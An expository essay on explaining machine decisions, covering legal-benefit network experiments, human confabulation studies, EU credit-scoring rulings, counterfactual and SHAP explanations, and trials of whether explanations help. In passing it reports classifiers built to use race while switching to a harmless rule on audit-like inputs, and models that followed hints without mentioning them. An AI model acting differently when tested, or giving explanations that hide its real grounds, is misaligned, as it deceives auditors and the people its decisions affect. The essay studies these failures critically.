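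This is a good description of why people accept the judge's written reasons. But it makes an explanation's success depend on what the recipient can do with it, and a false explanation may do well by that measure. The woman would understand the clerk who blames every refusal on debt, and she could respond by paying off her loans. If the real cause was her typeface, the lender would refuse her again. Esposito wants explanations to give people some control over what machines do, and the clerk's explanation gives the woman none. She doesn't need the full record of steps, but changing what the explanation mentions has to affect the outcome. Esposito also acknowledges that understanding an explanation does not guarantee that people will use the machine's results well.

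### A network that would pay a pension benefit to a child

It might seem that none of this matters if a system is nearly always right. A network that decides almost every case as the law requires has presumably learned the law. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, tested this with a welfare benefit that he had invented, which helped pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. Since he had written the rules, he could compare them with what the networks learned. A claimant had to meet six conditions:

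- be at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man
- have paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years
- be the patient's husband or wife
- not be absent from the UK
- have no more than £3,000 in capital
- live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient was staying there, or further away if the patient was an out-patient

A program generated 2,400 claims for training. Each contained 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant numbers, because someone who doesn't know the rules can't tell which facts to leave out. Half of the claims met every condition. The program made the rest fail, an equal number on each condition, and filled in their other facts at random. Bench-Capon trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers, and tested them on 2,000 new claims of the same kind. They decided 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 per cent correctly.

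He then tested the age condition with claims that met the other five conditions and ages from 0 to 100. The networks with one and two hidden layers approved claimants of any age, so they would have given the benefit to a five-year-old who met the other conditions. Age and sex somewhat affected the decisions of the network with three hidden layers, but it accepted people who were far too young, and its age thresholds for men and women differed by 15 years instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. Distance had no effect on any network's decisions.

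The networks could still score about 99 per cent because most failing claims failed several conditions at once. Bench-Capon calculated the result for a network that applies four of the conditions and ignores the other two. Of 1,200 failing claims, it catches the 800 that the program designed to fail one of those four. The other 400 have random values for the rest of their facts, so each of the four conditions catches roughly half of what is left: 200, then 100, then 50, then 25. The network wrongly accepts only 25 of the 2,400 claims. It correctly refuses a 30-year-old with £8,000 in the bank because of her savings, but her age has no effect on the result.

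When Bench-Capon tested the networks on claims that failed on only one condition, they got between 72 and 77 per cent right. He then trained new networks on claims of that kind. The one with three hidden layers never did much better than 80 per cent. The one with a single hidden layer scored 99.25 per cent on the original test, the same as before, but retraining had changed how it decided claims. Women now qualified from about 45 and men from about 50. Both ages were 15 years too low, but the five-year gap between them was right, and the distance rule was nearly correct.

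So a network could score 99.25 per cent whether or not it took a person's age into account. The weights did not reveal the difference either, since sex looked no more important in them than some of the irrelevant numbers. Bench-Capon could prepare the better training claims only because he already knew the six conditions. He thought real claims might resemble them, because people tend to apply when they have some chance of qualifying, and so would fail at most one or two conditions. But he warned against relying on this in a field whose rules nobody has worked out.

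### The same experiment with more data

These networks were tiny, and they had little to learn from. Verheij, who has written a commentary on the 1993 experiment, thinks its lessons about learning rules from cases are still valuable, and he helped to find out whether its results hold up. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated it with modern software, 50 times for each set-up, and added training sets of 50,000 claims. They also made separate tests for the age and distance conditions, much as programmers write a test for one part of a program. These are the average percentages of correct decisions by the network with one hidden layer:

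| Training claims | Ordinary test | Claims failing on one condition | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 of the original kind | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000 of the original kind | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 2,400 failing on one condition | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 failing on one condition | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

When the 1993 training was repeated, the networks were right 99 per cent of the time on the ordinary test. But they did no better on the distance test than a coin flip, which would score 50 per cent, and no better on the age test than a program that refused everybody, which would score 57.5 per cent.

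Twenty times as much data of the original kind helped only a little. A network that ignored age and distance but applied the other four conditions perfectly would score about 99.8 per cent on the ordinary test, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. The score would be that high partly because random claims fail some conditions more often than Bench-Capon's "roughly half". Only 6 of the 32 possible contribution records contain at least four payments, for example, and a random amount of capital between nothing and £10,000 is over the limit 70 per cent of the time. The kind of claim mattered much more than the number, and with 50,000 claims that each failed on one condition, the networks learned to change their decision at age 60 for women and 65 for men.

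Networks of this size can learn the two difficult conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and all the irrelevant numbers, the networks got at least 98 per cent right on both separate tests.

The researchers also tested networks on a real law, the Dutch civil code's rule that someone who wrongfully causes damage may have a duty to repair it. They expressed the rules in ten yes-or-no facts, which makes 1,024 possible cases. Networks that trained on all of them learned the law perfectly or almost perfectly. Others saw only about a third of the cases, which is closer to real life, and still answered 98 to 99 per cent of an ordinary test correctly. One condition of the law is that the wrong can be imputed to the person, because it was their fault or because law or common opinion makes them answerable for it. When the researchers tested this condition alone, the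 networks found a duty to repair in most of the cases that did not meet it. Steging and colleagues put the share at 87.5 per cent. Their accuracy figures imply a lower share, between about half and three-quarters, but either way the networks had largely failed to learn a central idea of the law.

If one of these networks came with a program that wrote "You owe damages because the harm was your fault", the decision would usually be correct and the sentence would usually be a good justification for it. But in most cases the person's fault would have had little influence on the network's decision.

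### Stockings and photographs

People's explanations can go wrong in the same way. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. From left to right, 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the shoppers chose them, so position had an effect. But the shoppers explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

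In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such word pairs, memorising them doubled the rate of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. The students gave reasons like "Tide is the best-known detergent" and hardly ever mentioned the word pairs.

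Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices, so they explain those choices using common beliefs about why people choose things. Outsiders who only read a description of an experiment tended to give the same explanations as the participants, which suggests that taking part gave no special insight. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 looks like the same thing, since it repeats what anybody would say about adding 36 and 59.

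Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for something nobody could be expected to know. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that some of the effects appear only in comparisons between groups, and each participant had seen only their own situation. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report what they are attending to while they work on a problem, but that their reports become unreliable when somebody asks them to explain it afterwards. In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested that the shoppers had compared the stockings from left to right and preferred the latest pair if it seemed at least as good as the others. If so, "this pair felt better" might be an honest report of what decided their choice, and position would have affected only the order of the comparisons. This is a serious objection to the claim that people are blind to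 their own reasons, although the shoppers were still wrong to deny that position had any influence.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided part of this problem in a 2005 study. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After each choice, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for the reasons. In 3 of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed at once in only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps. Including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent.

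Those who missed the swap explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. The researchers found no clear difference in detail, emotion or certainty between explanations of swapped and genuine choices. Most people who missed every swap were sure they would have noticed one.

The original experiment is strong evidence that people may sincerely explain, in detail and in their own words, a choice they didn't make. It doesn't show that they invent their reasons for choices they did make. Participants had little at stake and often only a few seconds to look, and somebody who has forgotten a face may describe the one in front of them. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an interviewer who helped people recall, step by step, how they had made some of their choices. For those choices,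 people detected 80 per cent of the swaps. The interview may have strengthened their memory of the faces as well as their insight into their choices, but the result shows that failing to notice a swap isn't inevitable.

### Should machines have to explain more than people do?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think people ask too much of machines because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Loan officers and judges rely partly on hunches they can't describe. A well-dressed applicant may do better than a scruffy one without the loan officer realising it. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest, even though the judge may not be able to say what gave that impression. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) reports, similarly think people object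 to unexplained algorithms more than to unexplained judges and doctors because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* uses an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose a woman stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house and thinks she spent too much last week. This explanation treats her as having beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. Her friends would learn less about why she isn't coming out from a description of how her brain is organised or the chemistry of its cells. Zerilli and colleagues hold that a machine's decisions need an explanation at the same level as the woman's. In one of their examples, an insurer tells a driver that he would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10 per cent of his driving had been at night.

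They think the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine is deciding, and they accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be fair if machines became far more accurate and less biased than people.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that machines sometimes do need an explanation at the level of their design. Their main example is the 2018 Lion Air crash, which killed 189 people on a Boeing 737 Max. A faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and a control program pushed it down. The most important fact is that the designers had let the program depend on a single sensor. Saying that the program "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct this leaves that fact out.

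They also argue that some networks have nothing corresponding to a belief that people could state. An image network might rely on one pixel's value to the seventh power, divided by the cube of another's and multiplied by other quantities. People can make up a belief for this combination, but by Dennett's own standard it would explain the network's behaviour only if it helped predict what the network will do next. Finally, engineers bear more responsibility for what a program does because they can inspect and rebuild it, which nobody can do with a brain.

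The crash is a strong reason to let investigators see how a system works, but it doesn't show that a refused borrower needs to see the same thing, and Zerilli and colleagues were concerned mainly with people in her position. The argument about pixels applies only to some networks. Researchers found features in Haiku that matched ordinary ideas such as Texas. A lender's network starts from incomes and debts, though it may combine them in ways that nobody has a word for.

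A simpler reason to ask more of machines is that they are much easier to test. A lender can run its network on one application a thousand times, changing a single fact each time. The same test wouldn't work on a loan officer, who would recognise the applicant the second time. To catch people giving the wrong explanation, Nisbett and Wilson needed identical stockings, and Johansson needed a card trick. If human explanations are often unreliable, that is a reason to check them where we can, and it doesn't justify leaving machines unchecked.

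Another difference, according to some philosophers, is that people who have given a reason often feel bound by it. A loan officer who tells one applicant that repayments above 40 per cent of income are too high will find it awkward to approve another applicant with the same figure. Even if his explanation was wrong about the first decision, it can help people predict later ones. Johansson and colleagues found a related effect in 2014, when people who had accepted a swapped photograph became more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. A separate program that writes explanations for a network has no such influence over the network. Engineers might be able to build in this influence, since training Haiku 4.5 in how it would reflect on a task also changed how honestly it did the task.

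### When does an associative system reason?

Describing a neural network's processing as associative leaves open whether its conclusions depend on the considerations that support them. So part of the common claim about neural networks, that they associate and therefore do not reason, does not follow. Brains also consist of cells that affect one another through connections of different strengths, and people do reason, at least sometimes. The staircase network applies a rule exactly, though no single unit contains the rule. When trained on suitable claims, Steging and colleagues' networks gave age very nearly the weight that the law gave it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed its J-space to answer questions with an unstated middle step.

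However, a system can respond to a fact without treating it as a reason. A thermostat responds to temperature, but if you hold a lighted match under it in a freezing room, it turns the heating off, and telling it about the match changes nothing. In 2014 the philosopher Paul Boghossian argued that people who draw an inference must take their premises to support the conclusion and draw it for that reason. A network that has learned a link between debt and default doesn't obviously take one to support the other. Müller goes further and says that expecting an AI system to explain its reasoning would require much more moral autonomy than people now attribute to such systems. He thinks we can instead ask that the people who use a system be able to explain the decisions they base on it.

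It is hard to say what "taking" consists of. It can't always be an extra belief that the premises support the conclusion, for a reason Lewis Carroll gave in an 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts two premises but won't draw the conclusion until Achilles adds a third, that the conclusion follows from the first two. It then asks for a fourth, that the conclusion follows from all three, and so on forever. At some point a reasoner simply has to move from the premises to the conclusion. Presumably this move counts as reasoning because the reasoner makes it when the premises support the conclusion and stops making it when they no longer do. Researchers can test for that in a network, as in a person, by changing the considerations and observing what happens to the conclusion.

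Suppose a lender's language model refuses the woman and says that her debts are too high. The lender can test this by reducing the debts on her application and changing nothing else. If her debts were the reason, the model should now approve her, or at least rate her more highly. For the test to work, the rest of the application has to be good enough for approval. Otherwise something else, such as a missed payment, might be enough for a refusal and hide the effect of the debts, just as a failed capital test hid the networks' neglect of age in Bench-Capon's original claims. Changing the typeface should make no difference. The models that followed hints without mentioning them failed a test of this kind.

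A harder test is whether a model would change its decision, as the loan officer would, if the debts turned out to belong to someone else. The lender leaves the debts on the application and adds a note that they belong to another woman with the same name. A model that treats debt as a reason should stop counting debts she doesn't have to repay, while one that merely associates large debts with refusal will refuse her again. The toy network approves her if her repayments fall far enough, but it has no input for whose debts they are, so it can't take the note into account.

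One success on the harder test would not prove much, because the model's training text may have included similar notes. The evidence becomes stronger as the changes become more varied and less like anything in that text. It also becomes stronger if changing the activations that represent debt inside the model has the same effect as changing the application.

A large enough collection of associations might pass all these tests, as a sceptic could object. But if it passed them in cases nobody had prepared it for, it would be hard to name anything that human reasoning has and its reasoning lacks. It might not care whether the woman gets her loan, and nobody could blame it for a mistake. Those are good reasons to keep a person responsible for the decision, but they don't affect whether her debts led to it.

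The result may also vary between considerations within the same system. In the Dutch cases, the networks with limited training did much better on whether an act was unlawful than on whether it could be imputed to the person. It is therefore useful to ask whether a network reached a given decision on a given ground. For example, a network can base a loan decision on the borrower's debts but not on her missed payments.

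## What should a person affected by a decision be told, and does it help?

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract at 10 euros a month because an automated credit check had rated her a bad risk. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know why. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which ran the check, told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that made her look very creditworthy. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled on her case in February 2025. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what a firm must tell someone after a decision like this.

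### Neither the formula nor the steps

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give this information to a woman known as CK. A second court, in Vienna, then had to decide what the firm should hand over, and it asked an expert. The expert thought CK should get her own data, the mathematical formula and the values that went into it, according to Richard de la Tour's advisory opinion for the EU court, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2024). In the expert's view, she should also get the details of at least 25 other people the firm had scored by the same method, so that she could check the calculation.

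The EU judges instead held that the GDPR entitles CK to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her data the firm used and how. The firm must explain this even if its calculations are complicated. The judges added that the Vienna court might find it enough for the firm to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

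So a lender would not meet its duty by sending a refused borrower 280,000 volumes of multiplications. The judges wanted people to be able to contest a decision, which they can't do without understanding "the reasons which led to that decision". The judges seem to have used "reasons" to mean causes, since a firm can say which data it used, and how, without defending its choice of criteria.

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The judges replied that a firm that claims this must show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A consumer-law commentary, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), calls this a first step, because consumers still have no direct right to learn how a credit agency weights their data.

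### What the judges left open

The judgment, which does not mention neural networks, requires an explanation to be concise and to describe the procedure "actually applied". A lender that uses a short points table can easily do both. With a large network, an exact account is usually far too long, so a concise one is usually approximate, and the judges did not say how much approximation they would accept. On a strict reading, a lender that can't give an account both short and true may not leave the decision to the network alone. On a more relaxed reading, one true statement about what would have changed the result is enough. The remark about different data favours the relaxed reading, but the judges offered it only as something the Vienna court "could" find.

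The judges also said little about how CK could check what the firm told her. She had good reason to doubt it, since a score showing excellent credit is hard to reconcile with a refusal over 10 euros a month. They held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the discrepancy, and that CK has a separate right to see her data and check that they are correct. Neither right lets her test whether the explanation matches what the program did.

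Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, think the judges made this worse by treating the formula as too complicated to be useful. A consumer may not be able to read it, but a specialist could simplify it for her or audit it on her behalf. This criticism is fair, and it applies even more to networks, because you can only check how faithful a summary is by running the original network.

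Some later German rulings require more detail than a list of changes. In LG Bayreuth (2025), the regional court held that a credit bureau must explain which inputs affect a score, how they affect it and how much weight each has. Other German courts resisted, and Janal (2026) complained in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that most civil courts had found new arguments for keeping their old position.

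On 21 October 2026, Germany's top civil court ruled on four cases brought against SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and a lower court in Dresden must hear the cases again. But *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes reasoning that went largely against the bureau. Where the score settled whether a bank or shop accepted a customer, SCHUFA must tell that customer what rating it gave to each kind of information, such as past defaults or length of credit history, and how much each rating counted. It can't refuse simply by calling the method a secret.

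By then SCHUFA had changed its method. Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* reports that in March 2026 the company replaced a score based on about 250 facts with one based on 12 criteria, each worth a stated number of points. People can now recalculate their own scores. For a credit bureau, at least, using a simple model may be easier than explaining a complex one.

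### A second right with an awkward starting date

The GDPR right covers decisions that a computer makes alone, including a score that a lender relies on heavily. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. A person seriously harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies to "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced by Springlex, the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

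It is hard to say when this right begins. On paper, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's original general starting date. Amendments of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems on the Annex III list to 2 December 2027, but they did not change Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

However, the rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk is among those postponed. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right before then. A borrower could answer that Article 86 refers to the list directly. Under the amended Act, systems in use before the postponed date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A bank that keeps an old network might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 for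 years, although the GDPR would still apply to fully automated refusals.

National courts have started asking the EU court what Article 86 requires. In *YETTEL BULGARIA* (EUR-Lex, 2025), a Bulgarian court asks whether a phone company's customer may know which parameters went into her automatically produced invoices. In another case, recorded by EU Law Radar, a court asks whether it is enough that an expert has checked the outcome. If so, a customer could learn that her bill is right without learning how the company calculated it.

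### Four true answers for one borrower

The change the EU judges had in mind is what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation, a statement of which change in the input would have changed the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell recommended it in 2018 as a way to explain decisions without opening the black box. A program looks for

x′ = the application closest to x that gets the other decision

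where x is the real application. It needs only to run the network on different applications.

The lender's toy network gave the woman with heavy debts a score of −0.51, and it approves anything above zero. Her missed payment had entered the network as 0.5. Without it, the calculation would have been:

- Unit A: 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0 = 0.10
- Unit B: −0.3 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.39
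- Output: 1.2 × 0.10 − 1.5 × 0.39 + 0.6 = 0.135, so the lender approves

Other changes work too:

| Change to her application | Output |
|---|---|
| None | −0.51 |
| No missed payment | 0.14 |
| Repayments take 25 per cent of her income instead of 60 | 0.05 |
| Income doubles, and repayments still take 60 per cent of it | 0.08 |
| Income rises by half, and repayments take 40 per cent of it | 0.11 |

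The lender could truthfully put any of the last four rows in its letter. Whoever writes a program to look for the closest application has to decide how to compare unlike things, such as one missed payment and a third of someone's income.

Some rows are also more useful to her than others. She can't undo a missed payment, though she can wait until it drops off her record. She might be able to pay off some of her debts. The row in which her income doubles describes the network correctly but is misleading about her life, because the network treats her income and the share of it that goes on repayments as separate inputs. In practice, her repayments wouldn't double with her salary, so that share would fall. If she earned 50 per cent more and kept paying the same amounts, it would fall from 60 to 40 per cent, as in the last row, and she would get the loan.

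Because a decision can have many true explanations, a firm can choose the one that suits it. Langenbucher and Bauer warn that if nobody else has the model, only the firm can produce these explanations, and it has an interest in making its decisions look good. If the lender's network reacted to postcodes as well as debts, the lender could mention only the debts in every letter without writing anything false. Langenbucher and Bauer want a neutral body, probably a regulator, to examine the model directly and produce explanations in a standard form.

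### Giving each input a score

The other common kind of explanation, feature attribution, scores how much each input contributed to the result. A popular version is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners.

SHAP compares the applicant with a reference case. Suppose the lender chooses someone on the same income who spends 20 per cent of it on repayments and has missed none. The toy network gives that person 0.915 and the woman −0.51, a gap of 1.425. Changing the reference person's debts to match the woman's lowers the score by 0.78, and then adding the missed payment lowers it by another 0.645. In the opposite order, the missed payment lowers it by 0.765 and the debts by 0.66. Because the size of each effect depends on the order,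 SHAP averages over all orders, which gives −0.72 for the debts and −0.705 for the missed payment. Together these equal the whole gap.

Income gets zero here, because the two people earn the same. The result changes if the comparison is with someone who earns twice as much:

| Compared with someone who has | Income | Debts | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same income | 0 | −0.72 | −0.705 | −1.425 |
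| twice the income | −0.605 | −0.68 | −0.665 | −1.95 |

The woman's income had nothing to do with her refusal in the first comparison but mattered almost as much as her debts in the second, and both results are correct. In practice, SHAP usually averages over a sample of people, so the scores depend on who is in the sample, and a letter that doesn't describe the sample is hard to interpret.

Someone could also exploit the fact that many attribution programs test a model on artificial cases, as TREPAN does. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that based decisions about real people on race but switched to a harmless rule for inputs that looked artificial. Neither SHAP nor LIME, a related program, reliably exposed the use of race.

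### Heat maps that hardly depend on the network

For photographs, attribution usually takes the form of a heat map marking the pixels that mattered most. If a network calls a picture a bird and the map highlights the bird's outline, the explanation looks convincing. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains the network should change a great deal.

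Maps from a method called Grad-CAM changed as expected, and so did those based on plain gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel affects the output. But maps from two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed much the same until the damage reached the layers nearest the image. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that such maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network.

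In a second test, they trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. The same two methods again produced maps much like those for a network trained on the correct labels. Someone looking at the map of a bird would recognise the bird and conclude that the network had too.

Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld objected in 2021 that the results depend partly on the pictures and the task. If the object is the only thing in the frame, a good method may mark it both before and after the damage, which is a reason for caution about rejecting a method based on one set of images. Passing the tests is also only weak evidence that a method works, because a map can change when the weights change and still mark the wrong pixels.

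### The same score from opposite rules

Some of the problems with attribution are mathematical. In 2024 Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues published impossibility theorems for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the comparison, as in the table above. It is linear if, when two models are added together, the scores for the combined model equal the sums of the scores for the two models. SHAP and integrated gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

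Suppose someone uses the scores to answer a yes-or-no question about the model near a particular case, such as whether a small rise in an input would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, if the model could be any of a rich enough class, which includes neural networks, then in the worst case

share of true effects found + share of non-effects correctly dismissed ≤ 1

A person who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so using the scores may be no better than guessing.

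Two small models show how this can happen. Each scores borrowers only on d, the share of income that goes on debt:

Model 1: score = 1 − d

Model 2: score = 1 − 2d + 3 × max(0, d − 0.4)

Models 1 and 2 both give a score of 1 to someone without debts and 0.4 to a borrower whose repayments take 60 per cent of her income. Compared with the debt-free person, her debts therefore count for −0.6 in both models. If she cuts her repayments to 50 per cent, Model 1 raises her score to 0.5, but Model 2 lowers it to 0.3. A letter saying "your debts counted against you by 0.6" would be true of both models, but under Model 2 she would harm her chances by acting on it, at least until she had paid off much more.

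The theorem concerns what could happen in a large class of models, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about any particular lender. Few lenders would want Model 2, and lenders can design a model so that extra debt never raises a score. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend deciding what one wants to know and then testing the model on that directly. For example, the lender can rerun the woman's application with smaller repayments to see whether they would help her, a counterfactual test that takes less work than SHAP.

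### Are explanations after the fact a bait and switch?

Legal scholars have objected to both kinds of explanation. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that lawmakers ask for the actual reasons behind a decision and get something else. An explanation made after the fact is not the only one possible, so it gives people poor guidance on what to do next. Babic and Cohen call the programs that produce these explanations "insincere-by-design", because they are separate from the program that made the decision and may name factors that did not drive it. Such an explanation also can't support blame, since we usually judge people by what moved them to act, and it may not reveal that.

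Babic and Cohen prefer models that people can read, such as small decision trees, while accepting that these are sometimes less accurate. They think it is better to admit any loss of accuracy than to require explanations that hide it. They argue from law and ethics, but their conclusion is close to Rudin's.

The charge of insincerity is strong against heat maps that barely depend on the network, and against simplified copies of a model. It is much weaker against a counterfactual that the lender has checked by running the network itself. The statement "With no missed payment, we would have approved you" is then true regardless of when the lender found it out. Timing alone can't be the problem, since judges often write their reasons after reaching a view, and Zerilli and colleagues would point out that loan officers do no better.

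The lender's refusal of the woman depended on several things, and a single explanation would hide that. The lender can give her two or three, including at least one she can act on. She can also use them to catch mistakes. If the letter cites a missed payment and she has never missed one, she knows what to dispute, even if she has no idea how the network works.

A counterfactual can't show her that the lender's criteria are good, which is why Loi, Ferrario and Viganò want organisations to make their goals and values public. SmarterArticles' blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes recent work by three researchers in Germany who argue that the most popular explanation methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong. Their claim is right if "wrong" means unjustified.

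Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests that organisations that can't explain each decision in detail could offer stable published principles, a short letter of reasons when the consequences are serious, and a review by someone who will respond to objections. He is concerned with whether people accept a system's authority, and cites research showing that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when they get reasons they can follow. But a reason people can follow may still be false, so the review matters more than the letter, because it gives someone the job of checking whether the letter is true.

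### People who understood the model and missed its mistakes

Experiments can partly answer whether explanations help. An explanation might help someone understand a system, trust it, or make better decisions, but achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. In trials of machine-learned rules for games, some people did worse when given a correct rule than when given none.

In a series of experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate the prices of flats in New York. Participants first saw a computer model's estimate. Some also saw how it was calculated, in a short sum that added or subtracted a stated amount for each feature of the flat, while others saw only the estimate. The model used either two features or eight, but its estimates were almost the same in each case, so the groups differed mainly in what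 they could see.

People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its estimate for a new flat, which is one measurable form of understanding. But they did not follow its estimates any more closely than the others did. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see its workings were worse at correcting for it.

One such mistake concerned a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added so much for each bathroom that its estimate was far too high. People who looked at the workings could see the large sum for bathrooms, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from how odd the flat was. In a later experiment, people corrected the error better when a notice pointed out the unusual features. This is encouraging for the refused borrower, because a letter can list the facts the lender used and ask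 her to check them.

The model was only a weighted sum, though, and the participants were online volunteers with little at stake. A trained valuer might have noticed the bathrooms at once.

In a 2023 study, Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne tested counterfactual explanations in four experiments with 731 people. An AI system judged, for example, whether someone had drunk too much to drive. Some participants read causal explanations ("because you drank so much...") and others read counterfactual ones ("if you had drunk less..."). Participants rated the counterfactuals as more helpful, but were no better at predicting the system's decisions after reading them. In a second experiment, people made the decisions themselves, and the counterfactuals improved their accuracy more. Helpfulness ratings alone would not have shown this difference between the two tasks.

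### Trust is easy to raise

Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis pooled 90 studies in 2025 and found that people tend to trust a system more if it is explainable, though the link was only moderate. More trust is good only if the system is trustworthy. In a small 2019 study, Malin Eiband and colleagues gave some users of a nutrition app empty explanations, roughly "we recommend this because we calculated it". These users reported about as much trust as users who got real explanations.

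In experiments that Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues published in 2021, people judged whether reviews were favourable and answered questions from a law school entrance test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants gave them advice. The advice helped. Adding explanations did not help further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

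Max Schemmer and colleagues combined the experiments available in 2022 and found that people who got advice with an explanation did better than people who worked alone, but no better than people who got the same kind of advice without an explanation. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the advice.

A larger 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone points the same way. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the system explained its advice made no significant difference. That finding comes mostly from comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks and participants, so the analysis could have missed a modest benefit. It also combined good and bad explanations, and given what Adebayo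 and colleagues found, some of them may have had little to do with the model.

The best single trial of a safeguard comes from medicine. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from short case histories with X-rays. The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without help. A good AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it came with heat maps, but the difference between the two gains was small enough to be chance.

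The researchers also built deliberately flawed models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The heat maps for these models marked parts of the X-ray that had no bearing on the diagnosis, so in principle a clinician could see that something was wrong. The flawed models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The true effect of the heat maps could be anywhere from a 2.7-point loss in accuracy to a 7.2-point gain. They may have prevented some wrong diagnoses, but most of the loss in accuracy remained.

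Nearly all these experiments study people who use a system's advice. The refused borrower wants to know whether the lender made a mistake, and what to do if it didn't. She isn't trying to predict the network's output or decide whether to lend. Her trust in the lender is a poor measure of whether an explanation helped her, because a reassuring letter could increase that trust even if her file still listed a debt she didn't owe. A fairer trial would put known errors into some applications, send people different kinds of letter, and count how many errors the recipients found and got corrected.
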